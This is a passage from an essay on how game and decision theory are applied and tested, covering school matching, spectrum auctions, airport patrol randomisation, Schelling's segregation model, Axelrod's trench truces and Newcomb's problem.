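3. Fay applies to North, which prefers her to Eli and rejects Eli.
4. Eli applies to West, which has a free place. Nobody is left without a school, so the places become final.

Dana goes to South, Eli to West and Fay to North. This matching is stable, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Dana would prefer North, for instance, but North prefers Fay. The result is the same whether Fay likes North almost as much as South or much less.

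Stability can leave students worse off. Dana and Fay would both like to swap, since each would then have her first choice and Eli would still be at West. But Eli could then complain that North had taken Dana, whom it ranks below him. Before using the procedure, someone has to decide whether to respect the schools' rankings even when students would be better off otherwise.

Students can also safely be honest about their preferences. Dana lost nothing by applying to North first, because South considered her in the second round exactly as if she had applied there at the start. If she had put South first to be safe, she would still have ended up at South. If Eli had preferred West, Dana would have missed a place at North by doing so. But Alvin Roth proved in *The Economics of Matching* (1982) that no procedure can always produce a stable matching and also make honesty the best policy for all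 participants on both sides. This limit matters less when a school ranks students by published rules, such as distance from home, because the school then has nothing to misreport.

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer write in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment* that this safety is one of the main reasons many American school districts adopted deferred acceptance. Boston's public schools use a version of it, as does the national system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. Kidney exchange works on a related principle. A patient whose willing donor has the wrong blood type can swap donors with another patient in the same position. In a procedure called top trading cycles, each participant points to his favorite available option, and whenever the pointing forms a closed loop, everyone in the loop trades. For kidneys, doctors can supply much of the ranking from blood and tissue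 tests.

### Who deserves credit for the spectrum auctions

In 1994 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the American radio spectrum, began to auction licences. It had previously given them away, first after political hearings and later by lottery. Economists helped write the auction rules, and Guala (2001), in *Building economic machines*, calls the result one of the few cases of economic engineering to be widely acclaimed and copied. By 1996 the FCC had held seven auctions, sold several thousand licences and raised $20 billion, more than either the government or the industry had expected.

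The licences were much harder to sell than a painting because companies kept their valuations secret and a licence for Minneapolis was worth more to a company that already had the one for Chicago. The FCC put all the licences in an auction on sale at once and took open bids in rounds until nobody raised a bid. Bidders who were inactive for too long lost the right to bid later, and the FCC adjusted the minimum bid increase according to how much bidding there was. The full rules were more than 130 pages long.

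John McMillan, a theorist whom the FCC hired, and Preston McAfee, who advised a bidder, credited game theory with the main design decisions, and Fortune magazine called the auctions a triumph for game theorists. Alexandrova and Northcott examined those decisions and found that theory had rarely settled them. One decision was whether bids should be open or sealed. In an open auction, each company can see that others also think a licence is valuable, so it has less reason to fear that it will win only because it overestimated the value most. That should lead to higher bids. But companies that can see each other's bids can also collude more easily, which lowers the price. Theorists had identified both effects but could not tell which was larger, and McMillan admitted that the FCC had to make a judgement call. Theory also could not settle whether to let companies bid for packages of licences,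 because the answer depended on how much more the licences were worth together, which nobody outside the companies knew.

There was also no model of the whole auction. Most available models described the sale of a single item to perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets, and nobody could work out what would happen without those assumptions.

Charles Plott tested the auction rules on students. His team gave each student a sheet stating what the licences were worth to them, so the experimenters knew the payoffs, unlike in the real auction. They found that the effect of a rule depended on the other rules and even on the software. In one format, where the price rose until only one bidder remained, students stayed in just to make a rival pay more, and did so more when they knew that rivals were still bidding. Hearing a key click in a shared room could be enough to tell them. The team ran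 auctions on the FCC's own software and then paid the students to look for ways to wreck them.

Laboratory experiments also provided evidence on whether the licences went to the companies that valued them most, which could not be checked in the real auction. Alexandrova and Northcott report an argument by Guala. In laboratory auctions designed to resemble the real one, experimenters could check that the final prices were efficient. Prices in the real auction followed a similar path, so they were probably efficient too. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, since the experimenters had to guess the companies' valuations to make the laboratory auctions resemble the real one.

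Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that an auction model works as an "open formula", a sentence such as "open auctions reduce the fear of overpaying under conditions …" with the conditions left blank. Experimenters fill in the blank by finding a combination of rules, software and surroundings that makes the sentence true. Alexandrova and Northcott compare auction designers to racing engineers, who all know the same physics and win or lose by how much they can test. In their view, the success of the auctions is evidence for the particular mechanism that the FCC used, but not for the models.

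They are persuasive about the individual models, but their conclusion is harsh on theory as a whole. They accept that the FCC could not have designed the auction without modern auction theory, and nobody has tested how much credit theory deserves by having experimenters try to build such an auction without it. The auctions' success is also disputed. Edward Nik-Khah argues that they achieved nothing except large revenues and failed to meet the government's other aims, such as spreading ownership and bringing wireless services to rural areas.

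Later auctions support the comparison with racing teams. In 2000, Switzerland offered four telephone licences in an auction with rising bids. Nine companies were interested, but the weaker ones gave up when faced with stronger rivals, and the government allowed companies to bid jointly. Four bidders remained for the four licences, which sold for a fifteenth of what the government had hoped. Klemperer (2002), himself an auction theorist, wrote that good auction design is "mostly good elementary economics" and that most of the theoretical literature is of secondary importance. Much of that literature assumes a fixed number of bidders who do not cooperate, and neither assumption held in Switzerland.

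### When honest answers do not arrive

A proof that participants do best by reporting their true preferences helps the designer only if they believe it and act on it. Hassidim and colleagues were able to check this in Israel, where two of them had designed a matching system for graduate programmes in psychology. Some programmes offered the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The scholarships were prestigious and unconditional, and the programmes never saw the rankings, so almost no applicant could have had a reason to prefer the unfunded version.

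In 2014 and 2015, 704 of the applicants' preference lists included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them, or 19.5 per cent, the applicant had ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The applicants were graduates making an important decision, and every email from the matching system had told them to give their true preferences. When the researchers telephoned applicants, they most often said that they had little chance of funding or hoped to improve their chances of admission. Applicants whom no programme had found acceptable were about twice as likely to make the mistake.

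Misreporting did not often cost them money. Of 130 applicants who misreported in this way, between 3 and 10 lost a scholarship as a result. Most of the others would not have won one anyway. But the researchers could detect only this type of misreport. An applicant who moved her favourite programme down her list for the same reason would have looked honest. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, the published version of the study, reports survey evidence that such misreports are also common. An official who uses the lists to measure which programmes people want will therefore misjudge some applicants' preferences.

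In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Shengwu Li (2017) proposed a reason why people make these mistakes and a way to prevent them. Suppose Ann values an object at $10 and is thinking of bidding $11 in a sealed second-price auction. If she bids $11 she might win at $6, and if she bids $10 she might lose. To see that $10 is still the better bid, she has to compare the two bids for each thing her rivals might do. She can skip that comparison in an auction where a clock raises the price and bidders drop out. When the price is $8, the best she can get by leaving is nothing, and the worst she can get by staying until $10 is also nothing. Li calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, whenever a participant could first depart from honesty, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of staying honest.

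He tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. In the last five of ten rounds, the second-highest bid in sealed auctions differed from the second-highest value by an average of $4.99, compared with $1.77 in clock auctions. Groups also divided four cash prizes. When the students submitted ranked lists, 36 per cent of the games ended differently than they would have if everyone had ranked the prizes by value. When the students took turns picking from the remaining prizes, only 7 per cent did.

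Experimenters in Berlin then repeated the auctions and added intermediate formats. In one, students submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play them out. After the first three rounds, watching the clock accounted for about half of the improvement over ordinary sealed bids, and seeing how many rivals were still in accounted for nearly 40 per cent. Bidding live, which makes honesty obvious in Li's sense, added about 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. A designer may therefore be able to keep sealed bids and let people practise with a display of the consequences. That would be useful for matching, because Li proves that top trading cycles with three or more participants has no obviously strategy-proof version, and reports that deferred acceptance has none either for some school priorities.

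### Patrols against an attacker who will not bid

Police do not know for certain which targets terrorists prefer. Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers to guard every road and terminal at all times, and an attacker could watch for gaps. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program the airport began using in August 2007 to randomise the checkpoints on its approach roads and the dog patrols inside its terminals.

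The program treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing. The police are the leader, and they set how often they will guard each place. The attacker can learn those frequencies by watching, but not where the dogs will be on a given day.

Suppose there are two terminals and one dog team, which stops any attack it meets. A successful attack would do 3 units of harm at the large terminal and 1 at the small one, and the attacker wants to do the most harm he can. If the team is at the large terminal with probability p, the expected harm is 3(1 − p) from an attack there and p from an attack on the small one. The police minimize the larger of these two numbers by making them equal, at p = 0.75. Either attack then does an expected harm of 0.75. Now suppose the estimate for the small terminal was wrong and the true figure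 is 2. The table gives the expected harm from the attacker's best choice in both cases.

| Schedule | Small terminal is worth 1 | Small terminal is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate by a fixed rota | 3 | 3 |
| Large terminal 50% of the time, at random | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Large terminal 60%, at random | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Large terminal 75%, at random | 0.75 | 1.5 |

An attacker who knows the patrol schedule waits for a day when the large terminal is unguarded. The police can halve the harm, without estimating anything, by tossing a coin each day to choose which terminal to guard. They can halve it again by calculating the ideal split of patrols between the terminals if their estimates are right, but with the wrong figure for the small terminal, the calculated schedule does no better than the coin.

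In practice, people who know the airport have to estimate these payoffs. ARMOR allows for some error by solving a Bayesian version of the game, in which there are several possible attackers, each with their own payoffs and a probability of being the real one. In the example, if the police think there is a chance q that the true figure is 2, guarding the large terminal 75 per cent of the time leads to an expected harm of 0.75 + 0.75q. Guarding it 60 per cent of the time leads to an expected harm of 1.2 whichever figure is true, which is better when q is above 0.6. But somebody has to estimate q too. A cautious police force could avoid this by choosing 60 per cent, since that limits the expected harm to 1.2. IRIS, a later program that schedules armed marshals on American flights, needed much more complicated inputs, and its designers had to develop new techniques for eliciting them.

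Pita and colleagues also let officers adjust or override the schedule. This sensibly protects against anything the model leaves out, such as roadworks, but officers who override the schedule predictably would give an attacker a pattern to exploit.

It is hard to tell how well such programs work, because attacks on airports are so rare that several quiet years would be likely under any schedule. A simulation can compare a program's schedules with those that officers used to draw up by hand, but if it relies on the same estimated payoffs, it cannot detect errors in them. The police can check more directly whether someone who has watched the patrols for a month can predict the next one. That test needs no payoffs, and it measures unpredictability, the part of the benefit that the coin also provides. The airport's continued use of ARMOR is evidence that officers found it workable, but it does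 not show that the program deterred anyone.

### People who cannot set the rules

The seller didn't need to know how much Ann valued the painting, because the seller set the rule that turned bids into prices. The airport police controlled only their own patrols and had to guess the other inputs. Someone facing a dilemma usually has even less control, so they need the missing numbers.

Ann would be in that position if the seller had chosen a first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid. Bidding her full $100 would gain her nothing, so she has to bid less, and how much less depends on what she expects her rivals to bid. If she thinks the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, a bid of b has a b/100 chance of gaining her 100 − b, so her best bid is $50. If she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between $60 and $100, her best bid is $80. Her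 value is the same in both cases, but she now also needs probabilities for her rivals' bids, which the proof about second-price auctions does not give her.

Players can sometimes change the rules together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two people could sign a contract that fines anyone who defects. Any fine worth more than 2 points makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, so they can set a high enough fine without measuring the temptation to defect exactly. They also need a court that can find out who defected and collect the fine, and the two Cold War governments had no such court.

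## Models as fables, analogies and explanations

Someone who cannot change the rules of a conflict may still want to understand it. Several theorists think an abstract model can help even if nobody ever measures its inputs, but they disagree about what people can learn from it and how much evidence must come with it.

### Rubinstein's fables

Rubinstein denies that game theory produces useful advice, and he has spent more than thirty years explaining what else it might be for. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), he described it as a study of the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not an attempt to predict what they will do. He thought a good model should represent a situation as the participants perceive it, even if that differs from the physical facts. For example, if two shopkeepers will both retire within thirty years, their trade has a last day.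 But if neither of them ever thinks about it, a game with no fixed end better represents how they see their position.

For years Rubinstein defended economic theory as a way of making everyday concepts precise. In his 2026 article, he says this was probably true of the classic work on rationality and repeated interaction, but he sees little of it in current theory. He is now comfortable only with the view that a model is a story. He used to begin his undergraduate course by reading aloud Chekhov's "The Ninny", in which an employer invents deductions until his governess's wages fall from eighty roubles to eleven. She thanks him, and he then gives her the full eighty and reflects on how easy it is to be strong. An economist might say that she gave in because she was in a weak bargaining position, but she may only have been doing what her society expected of a governess. A reader can learn that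 either explanation is possible without knowing what her job was worth to her.

Rubinstein (2017), in *Comments on Economic Models, Economics, and Economists*, says that a story can at best help us see that an outcome is possible, or that some element may be critical to it. He would check a model by whether its opening situation is plausible, not by whether its ending comes true. He can imagine a good story about a Jewish man and a Palestinian woman who meet as students in Jerusalem and marry, even if no such couple has ever existed. He would have no interest in a story about an Israeli man and an Arab woman who meet while both are serving in the army, because he finds that opening implausible.

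This position may be too modest, because learning that something is possible can change what a person ought to do, especially if she had been acting as though it were impossible.

### Schelling's city of coins

Schelling, the economist who wrote about commitment and nuclear threats, published a model of this kind in 1978. He wanted to know how black and white Americans could end up living in separate districts even if few of them wanted that. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, describes the model, which anyone can run on a table:

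1. Draw a grid of eight squares by eight and scatter dimes and pennies over it, leaving some squares empty.
2. Call a coin content if at least a third of the coins on the squares touching its own are of the same kind.
3. Move any discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content.
4. Continue until every coin is content.

The coins stand for members of two groups. Sugden ran the model on a computer and confirmed that they nearly always end up in sharply separated blocks. The rule does not require this. If alternating dimes and pennies filled the board, like the colours on a chessboard, every coin would satisfy the rule, because even a coin in the corner would have one neighbour of its own kind out of three.

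The coins separate because each move can cause others. Suppose a dime has six neighbours, two of them dimes. That is exactly the third it needs, so it stays. If one of those two dimes moves away, only one of its five remaining neighbours is a dime, so it moves too. It settles where dimes are more common, next to a penny that had two pennies among its six neighbours. Now only two of that penny's seven neighbours are pennies, which is less than a third, so the penny also moves.

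Sugden concludes that segregation appears if there is any preference, however weak. Simple arithmetic shows that this is too strong. Suppose a coin has eight neighbours, each equally likely to be a dime or a penny.

| Neighbours of its own kind that a coin needs | Chance that it is discontented at the start |
|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.4% |
| 2 of 8 | 3.5% |
| 3 of 8 (the one-third rule) | 14.5% |
| 4 of 8 | 36.3% |

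If one similar neighbour is enough for a coin to stay put, hardly any coins move and the city remains about as mixed as it began. So the lesson still depends on people's preferences being strong enough to start them moving, though nobody has to measure those preferences exactly.

Schelling's model is a counterexample to the belief that segregation must come from official policy or from people who want to live apart. He claimed at least that the mechanism it describes "could work". A mayor therefore cannot conclude from a map of a divided city that its residents are hostile to one another, and she should not assume that the districts will mix once she abolishes every discriminatory rule.

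To claim that the model explains a particular city, a researcher must also show that residents have preferences of roughly the right strength, that they move house because of them, and that they are as free to move as the coins in the model. She has to deal with rival explanations too, because landlords who turn away black tenants, banks that refuse black borrowers and differences in income could all produce a similar map. To tell these causes apart, she could look at who applied for houses and was refused, why families left, and what happened in districts where discrimination had ended. Schelling's own evidence included the dining tables at a baseball training camp, where a player might happily join a mixed table but feel awkward as the seventh man at a table with six of the other colour. The example makes the preference believable, but choosing a table is not much like choosing a house.

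### Inferences from an invented world

Sugden thinks a model like Schelling's can support conclusions about real cities even before anyone has done that work. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland, because she assumes similar forces are at work there. Sugden suggests she could reason the same way from an invented city. If mild preferences cause segregation in the model, and real cities have both, she has some reason to believe that the preferences cause segregation there too.

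Sugden thinks that how much reason she has depends on how credible the invented world is. He compares a model to a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but behave as such people would. The model's assumptions should fit together and agree with what we know about causes in the real world. It also helps if the result still holds when the model is changed. Sugden is fairly confident that it would hold with triangles or hexagons instead of squares, which matters because no real city is a grid. But he admits that such checks only support inferences from one model to other models, and that applying the result to a real city still requires a leap.

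That inference is less secure than Sugden's comparison with Baltimore suggests. Baltimore is a real city, so it is affected by causes that nobody has thought of, and these may affect Cleveland too. Schelling's grid contains only the causes he put into it. The resemblance between the two maps is also weak evidence, since strong prejudice would divide the city as well. Sugden later regretted calling Schelling's strategy clearly "realist", meaning that it aimed to identify actual causes. But in *How fictional accounts can explain* he still defended the main idea against the philosopher Julian Reiss by rejecting the principle that only true accounts can explain.

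*Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2013) treats a model as one more case to compare with the problem at hand, as a doctor might recall an earlier patient, without relying on general claims about cities. One of its examples starts from the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers stay in education longer to show employers how able they are. A student who knows the model hears that a new lawyer in town has signed a five-year lease on an office, although she could have had a six-month lease at the same rate. The student may see that the lawyer, like Spence's workers, is sending a signal: only a lawyer who expects plenty of business can afford the commitment, so it reassures clients. The same student might also work out why a peacock has such a heavy tail. If Spence had added scholarships, different types of college and students who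 enrol out of boredom, his model would have been more realistic, but the student would have been less likely to notice the resemblance.

On this view, a false assumption does not refute a model. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. Refusal leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, the proposer offers almost nothing and the other player accepts. In experiments, people often refuse small offers. Gilboa and colleagues treat the theoretical result and the experimental one as two cases, and an adviser has to judge which her client's negotiation resembles more.

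This account describes well how economists use models, but all the difficulty lies in judging resemblance, which the theorist leaves to the user. Two advisers can pick different cases without either making an identifiable mistake. Gilboa and colleagues accept that such predictions can be tested only if someone commits in advance to a way of measuring similarity. They also give theoretical and real cases the same standing, which is hard to accept. Each new group of people who refuse small offers gives us more reason to expect refusals, whereas proving the theorem again tells us nothing new, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

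### Truces in the trenches

The best-known attempt to explain a real event with the Prisoner's Dilemma concerns the First World War. On parts of the Western Front, British and German soldiers stopped trying to kill each other, against their commanders' orders. Some truces lasted only through mealtimes or covered only certain places, and others were complete. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that the soldiers were in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In his account, shooting to kill was defection, and fear of retaliation could keep both sides peaceful because the same units faced each other for so long. His evidence came from Ashworth's 1980 history, which was based on letters, archives and interviews with veterans.

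Northcott and Alexandrova, the two philosophers who examined the American spectrum auctions, went back to Ashworth's history in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (2015). They chose the trench truces as arguably the best detailed application of the game to a real case. They agree that much of the evidence fits the game. Soldiers answered a breach of the truce with limited retaliation, and they showed what they could do by expertly shooting up an empty barn. Experienced men taught newcomers the local rules, so a truce could outlast the soldiers who began it.

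Axelrod's most striking evidence is how the truces ended. Senior commanders began to order frequent raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers who had been shooting to miss could not fake a raid, because headquarters could check for prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. Each real attack provoked another, and the truces collapsed.

Northcott and Alexandrova then compare the rest of the history with Axelrod's analysis. Axelrod expected the soldiers to play tit for tat, the strategy that had won his computer tournaments.

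| Tit for tat between two players | Ashworth's history |
|---|---|
| Each breach brings one in return | Retaliation was typically three times as strong as the breach |
| Players who begin by cooperating never defect | Breaches were common, and soldiers had to find ways to stop the cycles of revenge |
| Nothing about where truces form | Truces held about a quarter of the time, overwhelmingly between non-elite units |
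| Each side is a single player | Infantry, gunners and commanders on the same side wanted different things |
| Nothing about morality | Truces turned into rituals, and soldiers came to feel that breaking one was wrong |

Axelrod himself acknowledged the scale of the retaliation and the importance of ritual and morality, but the other omissions are at least as serious. An explanation of why truces formed should also explain why most of the front had none, and Ashworth's answer relies on the different attitudes and incentives of elite and ordinary units. The two-player game also leaves out some of the soldiers' cleverest tactics. Infantry could not easily hit the enemy's artillery, so when enemy guns shelled them, they had their own gunners shell the enemy's infantry, who then pressed their artillery to stop.

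Northcott and Alexandrova do not think the Prisoner's Dilemma could have helped a historian notice how reciprocity works either, because the soldiers already understood it. One of them wrote a story in which British troops, ordered to raid, visit the Germans and offer a stray German dog and some money in exchange for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse but offer a fresh corpse instead, on condition that the British bury it decently. Headquarters receives the body, and the truce survives. The soldier wrote this thirty years before anyone described the Prisoner's Dilemma, but he knew exactly why raids threatened the truce and what it would take to get round them.

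Other critics doubt that the soldiers were in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Methodology as ideology*, Gelman argues that the soldiers immediately reduced their own risk by holding their fire. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) restates his question of why shooting at the enemy would be in a soldier's interest. The game requires each side to prefer shooting even if the other side holds its fire. If a soldier who shoots mainly gives away his position, he has no temptation to shoot, and the truce can last without the threat of future punishment. Gelman later noted on Good Authority that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same point in 1986.

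A reader of Gelman's 2010 blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* objected that he had ignored repetition. In a single encounter, the reader argued, soldiers would do better to shoot the enemy and go home to fame and money. But this assumes the reward that Gelman doubts. Repetition can explain why people resist a temptation, but it cannot show that they had one. Gelman's account, however, does not easily explain why soldiers showed off their marksmanship and retaliated so heavily if neither side had any reason to shoot. Gunners were harder to reach, so they had less to fear from firing than the infantry did. The infantry may therefore have held their fire for their own immediate safety and still needed threats to restrain the enemy's guns.

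### Candidate explanations

A defender of models can accept most of this and make a more modest claim for them. The economist Dani Rodrik, whose book Rubinstein was reviewing in 2017, says that models add to the set of plausible explanations. Someone then has to find out which of them is true. Axelrod's model implies that truces were more common between units that expected to face each other for a long time, which historians could check in the archives. If they were not, even among ordinary units, his explanation would be hard to defend.

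Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All* describes another model, by the physicist Alexandre Morozov and a colleague, in which cooperation emerges among people who recognise one another and treat different opponents differently. This model would be a reason to study how soldiers in the trenches identified the unit opposite, which may matter if elite units rarely kept truces.

Theorists can also check whether a candidate explanation depends on arbitrary details. Axelrod's explanation did. Northcott and Alexandrova report that other simulations have not reproduced the superiority of tit for tat and have often favoured less cooperative strategies. There was therefore reason to doubt that soldiers would adopt it even before anyone counted their acts of retaliation. But a robust result would not have shown that Axelrod was right about the trenches, because it could hold in every version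 of his game even if the soldiers were playing a different one.

Northcott and Alexandrova complain mainly that hardly anyone goes on to do the empirical work. JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals, listed almost 16,000 articles on the Prisoner's Dilemma since 1960, yet they found very few careful applications to events outside the laboratory. Nobody had used the improved simulations to re-examine the trenches. In biology, a 2002 review they cite found almost no convincing examples of the game in nature. It accepted one involving a virus but questioned well-known cases involving fish and lions.

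They concede that a single case study proves little, and that the game shows very clearly how individual and collective interests can diverge. They also think it has helped some research, such as work on how entrepreneurs deal with investors. A model that suggests a good question is useful even if the answer is no. In the case of the trenches, though, a historian had already asked and answered better questions than the theorist's without using a model.

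### Ideal choosers as explanations

Another defence is that the Prisoner's Dilemma might tell soldiers what they should have done, even if it does not explain what they did. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that the advice is good only if the soldiers really are in that game. Weatherson, in *The End of Decision Theory*, rejects the idea behind this defence. He argues that decision theory describes how an idealised chooser decides. In his view, we should study her because she helps to explain real behaviour, not because we should copy her. Much of what she does makes sense only because she differs from us. Sometimes the differences are small enough to ignore, and then the theory is useful.

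Two filling stations on opposite sides of a road usually charge nearly the same for petrol. An economist can explain this by imagining drivers who notice every difference in price without effort and always choose the cheaper station. Real drivers are less attentive, but enough of them cross the road to keep the prices close. It would still be foolish for a real driver to imitate the imagined ones by comparing every station in the city before filling up, because that would take more time than the saving is worth.

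Imitating an ideal agent can do more harm when a good plan has several steps. In *Realistic Decision Theory*, a review of a book by the philosopher Paul Weirich, Morton (2005) warns that ideal theories prescribe actions that we can take but that turn out badly unless we follow them with actions that are too hard for us. He compares this with asking what Jesus would do, since Jesus could expose himself to temptations that other people should avoid.

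Suppose a woman with a gambling habit can meet a client at a casino or telephone him. Meeting him and then going home is worth 10 to her, telephoning is worth 6, and meeting him and staying to gamble is worth 0. An ideal chooser would go to the casino, because she would leave after the meeting. This woman knows that she leaves in time only three times out of ten, so going has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and she should telephone. Copying only the first half of the ideal plan is worse for her than ignoring it. She should go only if her chance of leaving in time is above 60 per cent.

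The example supports Weatherson's warning against imitation, but it also shows that his thesis goes too far if it means the theory can't advise anyone. The woman reached the right answer by calculating expected utility, and she predicted her later behaviour instead of assuming it would be ideal. This method needs another input, an honest estimate of her own weakness, which a person with a gambling habit may find especially hard to supply.

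Weirich proposes that people should maximise utility after making a reasonable effort to correct the mistakes they can. Morton doubts that this is always possible. People may not know which of their mistakes they can correct or how hard that would be, and he says that someone in that position "looks a lot like you and me". The gambler, for example, is free to walk out of the casino, so her mistake looks easy to correct, but she usually fails to correct it.

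The philosopher Julia Staffel defends a different kind of approximation in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). She argues that people whose probabilities do not fit together can benefit from becoming more coherent, even if they never become perfectly so. Suppose Ann gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.6, although the two should add up to 1. If she pays 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains and 60 cents for another that returns $1 if it stays dry, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1. One can also measure how inaccurate she is by adding up the squared differences between her probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 for what happens and 0 for what does not, so a lower score is better.

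| Probability of rain, and of no rain | Certain loss on the two tickets | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

If Ann lowers both probabilities to 0.55, she is still incoherent, but she halves her certain loss and is slightly more accurate whether or not it rains. This helps her at once, whereas the gambler's first step helps only if the gambler manages the second. If Ann instead lowers only her probability of rain, to 0.4, her probabilities add up to 1 and the certain loss disappears, but she is much less accurate if it rains. To know whether a change in that direction is good, she needs evidence about the weather, which coherence does not provide.

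## Abstract cases as tests of principles and intuitions

The example of Ann's two tickets reveals a fault in her probabilities even if nobody sells her the tickets. Philosophers use invented cases in a similar way to test principles about how to act. The moral philosopher Kamm (2024) compares such cases to scientific experiments and says they look artificial because they are meant to test theories and distinguish between them.

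In one case she discusses, a doctor could kill a healthy person and use his organs to save five dying patients. In another, from the philosopher Philippa Foot, the driver of a runaway trolley can let it hit five people or steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the doctor must not kill and the driver may turn. If they are right, the doctor's case shows that it is not always right to bring about the greater good, and the driver's case shows that it is not always wrong to kill one person to save five. The numbers are the same in both cases, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps whether the one death is a means of saving the five or a side effect.

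Theorists test principles of rational choice in the same way:

1. Take two principles that nearly always favour the same option.
2. Describe a choice in which they disagree, and fix everything else, including the payoffs and the probabilities.
3. Judge which option is right, and reject or revise the principle that favours the other.

The inventor of an abstract case stipulates the numbers, so nobody has to measure them, but the test is only as reliable as the final judgement about the case.

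### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) uses a version in which a woman faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box, or both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, or left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. He has been right 90 per cent of the time.

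| | He predicted one box | He predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so she can't change what is in the opaque box. If the box contains $1,000,000, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque one. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both leaves her $1,000 better off in either case, so it dominates taking one.

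The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. If she takes only the opaque box, there is a 90 per cent chance that he foresaw this and put the million in it. If she takes both, there is a 90 per cent chance that he left the opaque box empty.

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Neither argument needs a predictor with magical powers. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000p. Taking both has an expected value of $1,001,000(1 − p) + $1,000p, or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p. Taking one box therefore has the higher expected value when p is above 0.5005.

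| Predictor's accuracy | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow uses a predictor who is right only 60 per cent of the time, and the two arguments still conflict. They also conflict if we are badly wrong about what money is worth to the chooser. If she urgently needs $1,000, so that it is worth a tenth as much to her as a million, and an extra $1,000 on top of the million is worth nothing to her, the accuracy needed for a conflict rises only to 10/19, or about 53 per cent. The relative size of the prizes matters more. If the transparent box held $900,000 and she valued every dollar equally, the predictor would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time.

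### Causes and news

Dominance arguments go wrong when the act affects which state occurs, as when a householder decides against a smoke alarm because she saves money whether or not her house catches fire. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids this mistake by giving each state a separate probability for each act. Schmidtz and Wright explain that Nozick then found a similar weakness in Jeffrey's method, because an act can be evidence for a state without influencing it.

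In one of Nozick's examples, Joe's father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inherited disease that is linked to a taste for academic work. Joe would like to be an academic, but becoming one would be evidence that he is Stu's son. Suppose his chance of having the disease is 60 per cent given that he becomes an academic and 40 per cent given that he becomes an athlete. Escaping the disease is worth 100 to him, and the academic career is worth an extra 10. By Jeffrey's method, the academic career has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 + 10 = 50 and the athletic one 0.6 × 100 = 60. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to become an athlete for this reason, since his choice cannot change who his father is.

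Philosophers now call Jeffrey's approach evidential decision theory. Its main rival, causal decision theory, uses probabilities for states that the agent cannot influence, so these probabilities are the same whatever she does. If q is the woman's probability that the million is in the box, one box is worth $1,000,000q to her and two boxes are worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so she should take both whatever q is. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, states the general rule that agents should choose acts that cause good outcomes, even if those acts are signs of bad outcomes that they do not cause. Evidential theorists can reply that Joe already knows whether he is drawn to academic work. Once he has taken that into account, his choice of career gives him no further evidence about his father, so he should become an academic under their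 theory too.

Schmidtz and Wright think the real value of Newcomb's problem is as "something like an incompleteness theorem for decision theory". If we had complete confidence in dominance, we would take both boxes even when the transparent one held a single dollar, and if we had complete confidence in expected value, we would take only the opaque box even when the transparent one held close to a million. (With a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, the limit is actually $800,000.) Few people are happy with both results, and Schmidtz and Wright infer that we have to decide whether a rule suits a problem before we apply it.

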